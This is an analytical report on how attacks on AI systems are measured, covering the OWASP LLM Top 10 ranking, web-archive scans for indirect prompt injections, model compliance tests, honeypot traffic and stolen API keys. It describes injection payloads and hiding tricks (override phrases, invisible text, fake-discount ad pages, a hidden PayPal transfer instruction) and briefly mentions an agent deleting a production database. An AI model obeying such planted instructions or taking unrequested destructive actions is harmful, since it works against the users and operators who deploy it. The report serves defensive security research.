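Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the fullest account of the method, reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If both ranked it second, its score would be 2 and it would have finished ahead of prompt injection. Injection ranked first in the vote but outside the top ten in the incidents, so its score would be at least 3.5. An entry ranked third on both measures would also beat it. If injection ranked twelfth in the incidents, it would stay ahead of disclosure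 only if the incidents had a weight of less than one eleventh, or about 9%.

Averaging points instead of ranks could produce the published order. In an invented example, injection gets 90 points out of 100 from voters and 10 from the incident data, while disclosure gets 70 and 60. With votes weighted at 75%, injection scores 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70, and disclosure scores 67.5. Injection ranks first because voters preferred it by a wide margin, which is lost when points are converted to ranks. With equal weights, disclosure would lead 65 to 50.

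The ranking may also have used a rule based on tiers, since the project leaders told ReversingLabs that the incident data could shift an entry "by a tier" where perception and evidence were far apart. The published accounts of the method give the weights but not the scoring formula, and OWASP's announcement gives neither, so they do not show how much prompt injection's first place depends on the formula.

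### Two disagreements, explained in opposite ways

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but at least ten other categories appeared more often in the incidents, so OWASP must have considered more than ten candidates. Injection's low rank leaves its share of the incidents uncertain. If each incident counted in only one category, injection could have had at most about 600 of the 6,639 incidents (9%), because ten other categories had at least as many, but it could also have had only five.

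Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, which Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. OWASP's explanation is that companies now let a model's answers trigger actions. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a serious security flaw that does not exist, and an engineer on call spends three hours looking for it. An agent with permission to change the software might have altered it to fix the nonexistent flaw.

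OWASP concluded that the incident count understates the risk where incidents were unexpectedly few, and that voters underestimated the risk where incidents were unexpectedly many. Both conclusions may be correct, but a simpler explanation covers both cases. People who work in security think mostly about attackers, so they may overrate attacks and underrate accidents. Mend.io makes the point about accidents, noting that misinformation incidents involve no attacker.

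The classifiers may have added to the gap. OWASP's misinformation category covers wrong answers from a model, but databases of AI harms also contain many deepfake scams, some of which a program sorting thousands of records could easily put in that category. MIT, which uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, warns that the reports vary in quality and detail. OWASP could settle the question by publishing the classifiers' error rates and a sample of the records filed under misinformation.

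Misinformation is the clearest case of a risk that needs no attacker, but several other entries can also occur without one, according to the definitions in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, and only manipulation implies that someone meant harm. The coding agent that deleted a database on Replit would be an example of excessive agency. Sensitive information often leaks because users typed it in by mistake. An agent stuck in a loop can run up the same bill as an attacker. Even prompt injection, as OWASP defines it, can come from a legitimate user whose request has an effect the developer did not expect.

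The list therefore ranks risks to a product, which is what a developer needs when deciding where to spend money. It is limited as evidence about attacks because accidents may also affect the ranking. If every AI company had twice as many accidents next year but the same number of attacks, excessive agency and misinformation might both move up the list.

### Does good defence explain the low count?

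OWASP attributes the shortage of injection incidents to a "defence effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". By this explanation, a well-defended risk looks smaller in incident data than it is.

Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's results show that the best-protected models now resist nearly all of the older attacks that testers replay against them. Companies can also prevent harm without preventing the injection. If an agent's credentials can reach only one customer record, an attacker who takes control of the agent gets only that record. Dave Hayes of the login-software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that this has "turned a breach into a log entry". Events recorded only in a company's logs do not reach public databases.

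But Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the models' own resistance probably isn't keeping the incident count low, and much would depend on how many companies restrict their agents properly. The published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them, although ordinary criminals may not make that effort. OWASP refers to mature teams, so less careful companies should still be adding many incidents to the count, unless they are also bad at noticing them.

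The list's history is another reason for doubt. Defences were much weaker when the first edition came out in 2023, yet Wilson describes the risks at that time as purely theoretical. This shows that a low count can have other causes, though it does not refute the defence effect, because few companies then had anything worth attacking.

**The attack may go unnoticed.** An injection may leave no evidence, so its victim never reports it. Missed attacks cannot be the whole explanation, however, because vulnerability databases also contain flaws that researchers found on purpose, and a researcher who sets up an injection knows what happened.

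**An incident may be filed under its consequence.** NTTデータ先端技術 quotes an example from the OWASP document in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form. A user's AI assistant reads the text and uses that user's higher access rights to copy out private code or database contents. This counts as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and very probably excessive agency.

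*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) explains that OWASP's diagram arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final impacts at the centre. A single attack can pass through all three rings, but the victim usually discovers it at the centre. Suppose that 1,000 incidents began with an injection, and that classifiers filed 500 under disclosure, 300 under excessive agency and 200 under injection. The count for injection would be a fifth of the true figure, and the other two categories would gain 800 incidents between them.

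**The databases may be a poor fit.** Vulnerability databases suit faulty code better than model behaviour, as the KEV catalog illustrates, and databases of AI harms suit cases with a victim. An injection demonstrated against a chatbot, with no victim and no faulty code, fits neither well. Misinformation is also a matter of model behaviour, but it may have ranked near the top because a wrong answer that hurts somebody belongs in a database of AI harms.

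**Successful attacks may be rare.** This is consistent with the economic argument, as long as ordinary fraud pays better. Practitioners would then be reacting to impressive demonstrations. A catalogue of agent incidents compiled by the research firm AIMultiple is a little evidence against this explanation. Its largest category is fabricated claims about people and companies, but among incidents where an attacker exploited a weakness, the most common type is hijacking an agent's goal, usually through prompt injection. Injection may therefore be prominent among attacks even when it looks minor among all failures. The catalogue is a weak source, and it covers only agents, which are unusually exposed to injection.

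These explanations can all be partly true, but each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should be low | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Good defences | Success rate | Many blocked attempts, and more successes at poorly defended companies |
| Poor detection | Share of attacks recognised | Old agent logs contain successful injections that nobody reported |
| Filing by consequence | Share labelled as injection | Records sorted again by first cause move into the injection category |
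| Unsuitable databases | Share of known cases entered | Companies' private files hold many injections missing from the databases |
| Few attacks | Number of attempts | Even undefended agents receive few injections |

The easiest explanation to test is that incidents are filed by consequence rather than by cause, since OWASP already has the records. Two people could read a random sample of 400 and look for the first cause of each incident. If the records contain enough detail, they could estimate the share of incidents that began with an injection to within about five percentage points. OWASP could also let each incident count under several risks and publish the totals from both counting methods.

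The defence effect is harder to test. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the catalogue that Kumar and colleagues analysed, records whether each event involved a safeguard and whether it held. These records could show which safeguards fail, but not how many attacks the others stopped, because a blocked attempt rarely becomes an incident. Measuring that would require records of attempts against both well-defended and poorly defended systems, and the number of systems in each group. A rougher check would compare types of input. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so if good defences explain the low count, these instructions should cause more incidents per attempt than those in plain text.

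On present evidence, the better-supported explanations for the gap are that incidents are filed by their consequences and that the databases are unsuitable, since both follow from how OWASP collected and sorted its records. Good defence probably does reduce incidents at some careful companies, but it is too convenient as an explanation for the whole gap, because any low count could then be taken as proof of good defence. A low count of injection incidents is therefore weak evidence that injection is rare, and no evidence that it is common.

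### How the feared attacks have changed

In January 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small American research group, published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*. Its researchers divided a typical machine-learning system into nine parts, from the raw data to the outputs, asked what could go wrong in each, and identified 78 risks. They picked the ten most important without holding a vote or counting incidents, and put adversarial examples first and data poisoning second. The ten also included overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones, so experts were mixing attacks with ordinary failures well before OWASP did.

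Poisoning was also the main fear of the companies that Microsoft researchers interviewed that year. It now ranks fifth on OWASP's list, and adversarial examples have no entry of their own. Much of this change reflects a shift in the products companies build. OWASP's list covers language-model products, so the lack of a separate entry doesn't mean experts think evasion has stopped. The Berryville researchers considered machine learning in general, including the image and fraud classifiers that attackers still try to fool.

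OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Unlike the LLM list, which treats a model as one component of a product, the agentic list covers systems that act on their own. Its first three entries are hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing its identity or privileges. Prompt injection is still a common way to begin such an attack, but the categories now describe what an attacker does with the agent afterwards. Other entries, such as attacks on the messages agents send one another, would hardly have applied to most of the systems the Berryville researchers studied.

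Some attacks are also ranked only as part of a broader entry. OWASP's LLM list includes model extraction under unbounded consumption, along with runaway bills and overloaded servers. That entry rose from tenth to sixth in 2026, but readers can't tell from its rank whether practitioners had become more worried about model theft or only about the cost of running AI.

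## Scans of the public web for instructions aimed at AI

Prompt injections on public web pages are among the few attacks on AI that outsiders can count without relying on reports from victims or companies. Researchers can search a web archive for text that gives instructions to AI systems, then search a later edition to see whether the amount has grown. Several teams have looked for such text since late 2025 and found thousands of injections, most of them from site owners who wanted to keep AI away, promote themselves or play a joke.

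### Counting injections in 1.2 billion pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) has the most detailed count. It covers about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves billions of web pages a month. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers first collected phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations. They then expanded the list to 3,963 phrases by swapping in alternatives, such as "forget" for "ignore" and "commands" for "instructions". A program that searches for all the phrases in a single pass found 27,860 matches.

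Many of the matches were in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers had to sort them. They grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position on the page, judged whole groups together where they could, and read the remaining cases one by one. A match counted only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI, not as a quotation or an explanation. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, which gives these rates:

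9,676 pages ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million

285 hosts ÷ 24.8 million ≈ 11 hosts per million

12,075 injections ÷ 27,860 matches ≈ 43% of matches confirmed

The 43% figure overstates the accuracy of the phrase search. The researchers automatically counted every match in an HTTP header, which is technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display, as an injection. That rule is sensible, since hardly anyone writes a tutorial in a header, but it accounted for 5,408 of the confirmed injections. Of the other 22,452 matches, only 6,667 (30%) were confirmed.

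The confirmed injections were also clustered, averaging 34 affected pages per host. An owner who adds a line to a site's template puts it on every page at once, so one person's decision can make the page count jump. The number of hosts is a better guide to how many people are adding injections.

The paper's headline total is higher: 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. It includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which the researchers queried for the same kinds of phrases. Because those searches targeted injections, almost everything they returned was one, and the results can't be used to estimate how common injections are. One text, which tells an AI to repeat a fixed string forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts. At least 733 of those must have come from the targeted searches, since Common Crawl yielded only 285 hosts. Dividing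 the combined 2,042 hosts by the 24.8 million in the archive would give 82 per million, about seven times the correct figure.

### Who planted the text, and why

The site's own operator was responsible for most of the instructions aimed at AI found on the public web. This differs from the usual account of indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger slips instructions into something an AI will read.

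| Who added the text (Common Crawl only) | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 179 |
| Someone with a listing on the site, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 | 17.6% | 25 |
| User who left a comment or post | 220 | 1.8% | 81 |

A website operator can also be a criminal. To find out what the injections were meant to do, Khodayari and colleagues grouped texts with similar meanings and labelled each group by hand. These figures cover the combined collection, so they describe the injections found but not the web as a whole.

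| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to 20,249, nearly 5,000 more than the number of injections, because a text could have more than one purpose. This overlap matters for the largest row, "disruption", which the paper classes as offensive. The most common wording overall tells an AI to return random numbers, and in one example it also warns companies against training models on the site. Its author was probably trying to make the page useless to a scraper, a program that copies web content in bulk. Nearly all the "disruption" texts, 8,469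 of them, asked for nonsense or other spoiled output.

Bot detection usually relies on instructions that lead an AI to reveal itself. An employer might use a job advertisement to tell any AI writing an application to begin with "I AM A BOT", so that the employer can spot automated applicants. Another text contains instructions for AI visitors to open a particular page and give the name of their model and the answer to a sum.

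By a strict definition these are all prompt injections, since their writers want a model to act against the wishes of whoever deployed it. But the number of injections on the web could double without any criminal involvement, just because publishers are annoyed with AI companies or photographers object to scraping, and a security manager who hears of the increase will think of theft. Texts that would worry the manager were much rarer. The 13 written to obtain secrets and another 157 containing commands of the kind that delete files or databases make up about 1% of the collection.

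About 87% of the injections were invisible to human readers, but 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, code comments and descriptions meant for search engines. A site owner has an innocent reason to put a message for machines there. Many of the rest were deliberately hidden. When the researchers opened the pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 injections hidden by tricks such as white text on a white background, and only 236 in plain view.

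### How old the injections were

The researchers also checked earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection. The share was 77% for copies from six months earlier and 66% for copies from twelve months earlier. Most of these injections were therefore at least a year old by October 2025.

These figures don't show whether the number of injections grew. The method starts from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it misses every page whose owner had deleted one by then. Of the pages it includes, 66% had an injection a year earlier, which would mean the number rose by half only if none had been deleted. If a third of injections disappeared each year and the same number of new ones replaced them, the total would not change, but about two thirds of the injections present on any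 date would have been there a year earlier.

Deletions seem to be frequent. By January 2026, about three months after the archive's snapshot, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in the pages' main HTML were gone, though some of these sites may have shown different content to an automated browser.

### Whether models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 different injections from their collection. They asked 13 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to summarise each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. A person read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of writing the summary.

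| What the model received | Followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A snapshot of the page's structure as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text complied most often, in 8% of trials. The researchers' explanation is that a model reading code can see that a sentence is invisible or in a comment, while in plain text the sentence looks like part of the article. They warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses don't prove resistance, because many runs failed when the page was too long for the model. However, excluding the failed runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it.

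Across all four forms, models obeyed in 81 trials, or 1.6%. At that rate, an AI reading pages at random would meet an injection about once in 124,000 pages and obey one about once in 8 million. This estimate is rough, because the 100 test texts do not reflect how often each wording appears on the web, and summarising a page is simpler than most agents' tasks. Agents also don't read pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and more concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Job boards and shops had relatively high rates even among highly ranked sites, and people are likely to send agents to them.

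### Google's repeated scans

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, and reported how the results changed between them, which a single scan can't show. Its researchers first searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's model Gemini to classify each text by its purpose and by whether it belonged to the page's argument or looked out of place, and people checked the results. They needed all three steps because in early experiments most matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

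Google sorted the genuine injections into pranks, helpful guidance, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI away, data theft and destruction. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, one prank instructed AI assistants to tweet like a bird. The helpful guidance included requests to add context to a summary. One site tried to keep AI away by luring it to a page of text that never finishes loading.

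Google counted only theft and destruction as malicious, and thought most of those attempts came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. It found few advanced attacks. In particular, it found hardly any uses of the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, although copying one takes almost no effort. Either criminals did not expect such an attack to be worthwhile, or they were using the prompts somewhere Common Crawl does not reach.

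The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expected further growth. If the same rate continued for a year, the category would triple:

1.32 × 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 3.04

Two points can't support that calculation, because it takes at least three to show whether a growth rate is steady. Google repeated the scan on "multiple versions of the archive", so it may well have figures for the months in between, but it published only the overall change.

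Google also left out the number of malicious injections, and the uncertainty in the rise depends heavily on that number. The invented counts below all give a rise of 32%. The ranges are 95% intervals that allow for chance, assuming injections appear independently of one another.

| November | February | Plausible three-month change | The same pace for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | From a 22% fall to a 122% rise | Between 0.4 and 24 times |
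| 250 | 330 | A rise of 12% to 56% | Between 1.6 and 5.9 times |
| 2,500 | 3,300 | A rise of 25% to 39% | Between 2.5 and 3.7 times |

The rise could easily be chance if there were 25 injections at the start, but not if there were 2,500. Even then, the forecast for the year would depend on the pace staying the same. The true uncertainty is larger in every row because injections are not independent. For example, the 157 texts with destructive commands that Khodayari and colleagues collected came from only 24 hosts. The owner of any one host could have raised that total by 32% by copying the text to 50 more pages.

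Growth in the archive could also explain some of the increase. If one edition had 2 billion pages and a later one had 2.6 billion, the count would rise by 30% even if injections were no more common per page. Google calls the 32% a relative increase but does not say whether it adjusted for the number of pages.

### Later scans

The closest to a later measurement comes from Signals Corps, which sells security for AI agents. Its *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), published in October, covers the headers of 217 million responses in Common Crawl. It reports 7,959 sites with headers addressed to AI agents, including 30 injection attempts. Most of the headers only pointed agents to a file of guidance or to a server with tools they could use, according to Human Coders News' *Prompt injection via les en-têtes HTTP* (2026). A week later, the company published a scan of such guidance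 files, known as llms.txt, on 113,457 sites. Two of them contained injection attempts.

These results can't be combined with the 2025 figures to show a trend, because nobody has published two comparable counts a year apart. Khodayari and colleagues counted 5,408 individual header injections in 1.2 billion responses, often many from the same site, whereas the 30 found in 217 million seem to be sites. Comparing those two counts gives a 97% fall in a year, from 4.5 to 0.14 per million. Counting hosts in the 2025 scan instead suggests little change, since all the injections that operators had added, in headers or elsewhere, came from 179 hosts, or 0.15 per million responses.

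Most of the messages for AI agents in the October scans were ordinary communication. For every injection attempt in the headers, about 265 sites had some message for an agent, so a scanner that treated any text addressed to AI as an attack would be wrong nearly every time. Its error rate would rise over time if ordinary messages became more common.

### Cases from security companies

Security companies have published collections of individual cases, which show what some authors want but not how many such authors there are. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 13 cases. The most elaborate, clearly meant to make money, was a page advertising military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI that reviews advertisements to approve the page, using invisible characters, several languages and text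 that a script assembled after the page had loaded. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad-review system.

Unit 42 also gave percentages for all the injections it had detected but not the total, so a reader can't tell how many injections each percentage represents. Irrelevant output was the most common aim, at 28.6%. Data destruction came second at 14.2%, far above the roughly 1% of texts with destructive commands in the academic collection. The two sources' findings also differ on concealment, since Unit 42 found 37.8% of injections in visible text. Unit 42 drew on its own telemetry and sorted the texts by its own rules, so its sample and categories differ from those of Khodayari and colleagues.

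Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites by searching for phrases much like Google's. It calls the technique "actively weaponized". Some of the injections fit that description, such as a hidden instruction that gives the steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Others do not seem to. One asks for a secret API key but also tells the AI not to "spit out the flag", and a flag is what contestants look for in a hacking game. Another forbids an AI to answer questions about a blog and requests a poem about corn. A third, which tries to trigger a refusal, is labeled "AI funnies" in the site's code.

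Sewani thinks the same wording on several sites suggests organised tools, but copying would explain it just as well, since people who dislike scrapers share tips and jokes. In the academic collection, 54 wordings accounted for 95% of the injections, and the researchers saw no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

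The case collections also overlap. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the site with the $5,000 instruction. Unit 42's report and the academic paper both include a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The three reports came out within a few months and partly describe the same pages, so readers could mistake them for evidence of three waves of attacks.

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns that were more purposeful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One was a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers had manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages. That effort makes sense only if they expected agents to visit and hoped to profit from them. The campaigns also show a weakness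 in counting pages, because one page at the top of search results may reach more agents than a thousand obscure ones.

### What the scans miss

**Private channels** are the largest gap in these scans. An attacker who wants a company's documents would do better to email an employee whose assistant reads the inbox than to put a page online and hope the assistant finds it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that an injection in the material Google's assistant draws on may work without input from the user. No web archive contains those emails and shared files, so if criminals had used EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, their attacks would have left no trace in Common Crawl.

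**Social media and pages behind a login** are mostly absent too. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. Google knew of injections on social media but left them for a separate study. The site owners who disallow crawling may include some of those most hostile to AI, in which case the scans undercount protective texts as well as criminal ones.

A site can use selective delivery to show an injection only to particular AI agents and an ordinary page to everyone else, including the archive, so scans of the archive miss it. Scans of text also miss instructions inside images and may miss text that a script decodes only when the page runs, as on the page with the military glasses.

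A search for fixed phrases misses instructions that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound because it leaves out disguised and implicit instructions, instructions in most languages other than English, and anything else their list of phrases did not anticipate. They also report that 99% of the injections they found told the AI to override its task, but a figure close to 100% was likely because many of the search phrases were ways of saying that. The search would have missed an instruction that reads like normal product documentation and never mentions earlier instructions.

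The last gap also limits how well the scans can measure attackers' skill. Authors who use the best-known phrases are likely to be crude, so the low sophistication that Google reported is partly due to the search method. This bias may also change over time. Once security products block "ignore previous instructions", serious attackers have much more reason to drop the phrase than bloggers who use it as a joke. A scan with a fixed list could then show attacks levelling off while the dangerous ones were becoming more common. Adding new phrases would fix the coverage but make the results hard to compare with earlier years, unless the researchers also ran the new list on the old archives, which they could do because Common Crawl keeps its past editions.

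## Attack traffic seen by AI providers, honeypots and security firms

Web archives contain text that people have left for AI systems to find, but they don't record attacks on a particular server or account. The operators can often see those attacks, and since late 2025 AI providers and security companies have published several counts of them. The largest covers more than 16 million exchanges with one company's models. Most of the activity in these counts is scanning, theft and break-ins, and a small part is prompt injection.

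### What each observer can see

Every request that reaches a honeypot is uninvited, but not all are hostile. Some come from the search engines Shodan and Censys, academics, and people seeking bug bounties. Some attacks never reach a honeypot, such as a prompt injection that a criminal emails to a company's AI assistant.

AI providers see every request to the models they host, along with account and payment details, so they can notice when thousands of accounts behave alike. They can't see what a customer does with the answers. Security companies that scan public repositories can calculate what share of the files they checked is malicious, but they may not know whether anyone ran those files. Companies that watch criminal forums see what people advertise and discuss, which may differ from what those people actually do.

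### Probing of exposed model servers

Several honeypots imitate Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own computer. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so if the owner leaves it open to the internet, strangers can use the models, delete them or download new ones. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a Shodan search that listed nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers and a study that found 152,137 over 362 days.

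GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two machines produced 80,469 of them (88%) in 11 days. If they had started a few weeks later, the total would have been 10,934. The two machines tried more than 73 models with harmless messages such as "hi", apparently to find servers that would pass requests on to paid AI services. GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was compiling a list of targets, because the same machines had a history of exploiting more than 200 other flaws. That history is fair evidence of bad intent, but the machines stole nothing in these sessions. GreyNoise thought the other campaign it recorded, which tried to make servers contact an outside address, was probably the work of security researchers or bounty hunters.

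Elzer and colleagues ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

| What the visitor did | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read the software version or details of the models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Sent a prompt or other input to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Tried to download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

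Most of the prompts were sums, which a scanner can use to check that a real model is answering. Clear attacks were much rarer. Of the 3,832 requests to download a model, 82 gave a file path or web address in place of a model's name, in some cases to reach stored passwords or keys. Another 27 requests were attempts to plant a message that a model would give its users, saying that hackers had got in and asking for a bitcoin donation.

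Security firms differ on which traffic they count as attacks. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the agent-security company Zenity, recorded about 60,000 greetings and version checks from 235 addresses between February and June 2026, plus about 31,000 requests for lists of models. It calls these probes reconnaissance and says that none is a complete attack on its own. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* separately reports nearly 10,000 "attack attempts" on the company's decoys. If Zenity had counted the probes as attacks, as GreyNoise did, its total would have been about ten times as large.

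### Counting per decoy

None of these companies reports both the number of attacks and the number of sensors for two successive periods, so their totals can't show growth per exposed system. Two academic projects do report how many sensors they used. Elzer and colleagues compare their decoys with HIVE-AI, a honeypot that imitated five AI services. Other researchers ran it at a single site for 20 days.

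| Measure | HIVE-AI | The four Ollama decoys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests recorded | 16,682 | 290,887 | 17.4 |
| Requests per day | 834 | 3,463 | 4.2 |
| Requests per day per installation | 834 | 866 | 1.04 |
| Requests per day per imitated service | 167 | 866 | 5.2 |

A bigger honeypot network could easily look like a wave of attacks. The two projects' totals differ seventeenfold, but the ratio falls to 1.04 after dividing by days and installations. The difference is fivefold if each imitated service counts as a separate target. Even the ratio of 1.04 doesn't prove that traffic was steady, because the projects are not a before-and-after comparison and may have had different rules for what to record.

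The amount of traffic also depends on where a decoy is placed. The busiest of the four Ollama decoys, a simple one in a commercial cloud, received 1,859 requests a day. The quietest, a more realistic one on a university network, received 244 a day over the same period. A single address sent 63,690 requests to the busiest decoy, about 41% of its traffic. A company that moved its sensors from a university to a cloud could therefore report a sharp increase even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

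Total scanning traffic across the internet would also rise with the number of exposed servers. If each of 20,000 servers received 866 requests a day, scanners would be sending about 17 million requests a day. This estimate is crude because a few persistent machines inflate the average. If scanners treated new servers like the old ones, doubling the number of servers would double the traffic, even if attackers' interest stayed the same.

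### Break-ins to gateways and agent tools

Decoys for agent tools provide the best sign of a real change. Many AI agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to databases, code repositories and other services. In 2025 GreyNoise put MCP decoys online and found no evidence of targeted attacks. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) describes three decoys: one open to anyone, one that required a key, and one that imitated a developer's machine with an exposed key. The blog's author was surprised that not even security vendors were scanning for such servers.

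By the summer of 2026, attackers were exploiting MCP features. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes two flaws that attackers used against decoys running LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to several AI providers. One let in anyone who entered a single character as a password. The other let attackers run any command by pretending to test a connection, and they used it to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks using the second flaw.

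Attackers probably became more active here, since the baseline was zero, but the two firms used different decoys. GreyNoise imitated MCP servers, while Wiz ran a popular gateway with known flaws, at least one of which researchers discovered only in 2026. Wiz also gives no totals, so the size of the change is unknown.

Zenity's decoys received the first attempts to exploit another flaw in the same gateway, LiteLLM, within five days of the flaw's disclosure on 10 April 2026. Nearly 600 requests followed over six weeks, from only eight addresses. In almost 3,000 further attempts, from more than 20 addresses, attackers tried to make the gateway send its master key and its owner's provider keys to a server they controlled. These attempts made up about 30% of all those Zenity reported. One gateway may hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once, which makes it a more profitable target than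 a single chatbot.

### Stolen keys and resold access

An API key is a password that lets a program use a provider's models and charge the cost to the key's owner. Someone who steals one can use it immediately, sell it, or sell access to the models behind it. This helps explain why attackers go after keys so often. A working key has an obvious market price, while a hijacked agent is worth something to an attacker only if it can be made to do something profitable.

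The thieves adapt to the software they target. On LiteLLM decoys, Wiz saw attackers read the master key from the program's memory because it was not in any file on disk. Other attempts took less skill. Some attackers tried "sk-1234", the gateway's default key, and one machine that Zenity Labs observed tried 40 key values while sending about 23,000 greetings.

Some intruders only want free computing power. Zenity found one group that had used up its own paid credit and was running a workflow of five AI agents through an exposed server, which it had set as a backup for when other services failed. Another intruder used a hijacked server to run Strix, an AI agent for testing websites' security, against a French online shop. The agent was instructed to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Only the takeover of the server, not the use of Strix against the shop, counts as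 an attack on an AI system.

Other criminals also use stolen access. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The rise is in attacks that use AI, so it doesn't measure attacks on AI. The NCSC's explanation suggests that demand for illegal access is growing, but the agency gave no figure for stolen keys, and attackers who use open models don't need them.

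Other evidence of growth in this market is indirect. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums, and a 67% jump in talk about AI agents. That jump could reflect more theft or, equally, criminals adopting agents as part of a general trend.

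Some resold access comes from free trials rather than from theft from customers. Researchers at Okta, which sells login software, found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one that exploited free trial credits, such as $100 from Amazon's cloud service, to offer cheap use of Anthropic's models. Its operator could read every prompt that buyers sent. More generous free trials could increase this kind of abuse even if the number of stolen keys stayed the same.

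### Malicious models, packages and add-ons

Public repositories let attackers reach many victims with one upload, such as an infected model file or an agent add-on containing instructions for the user or the agent to install malware. Counts of malicious uploads look better than most attack counts because the number of files scanned is known, but they depend heavily on the definition of "malicious".

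In early 2024 the software company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. In April 2025 the security company Protect AI, which scans the same platform, reported "unsafe" or "suspicious" issues in 51,700 models after examining about 1.4 million repositories. The 500-fold difference is weak evidence about attackers' activity, because Protect AI scanned on a far larger scale and its categories included files that could run code, whether or not the author meant any harm. Many old model formats can run code by design.

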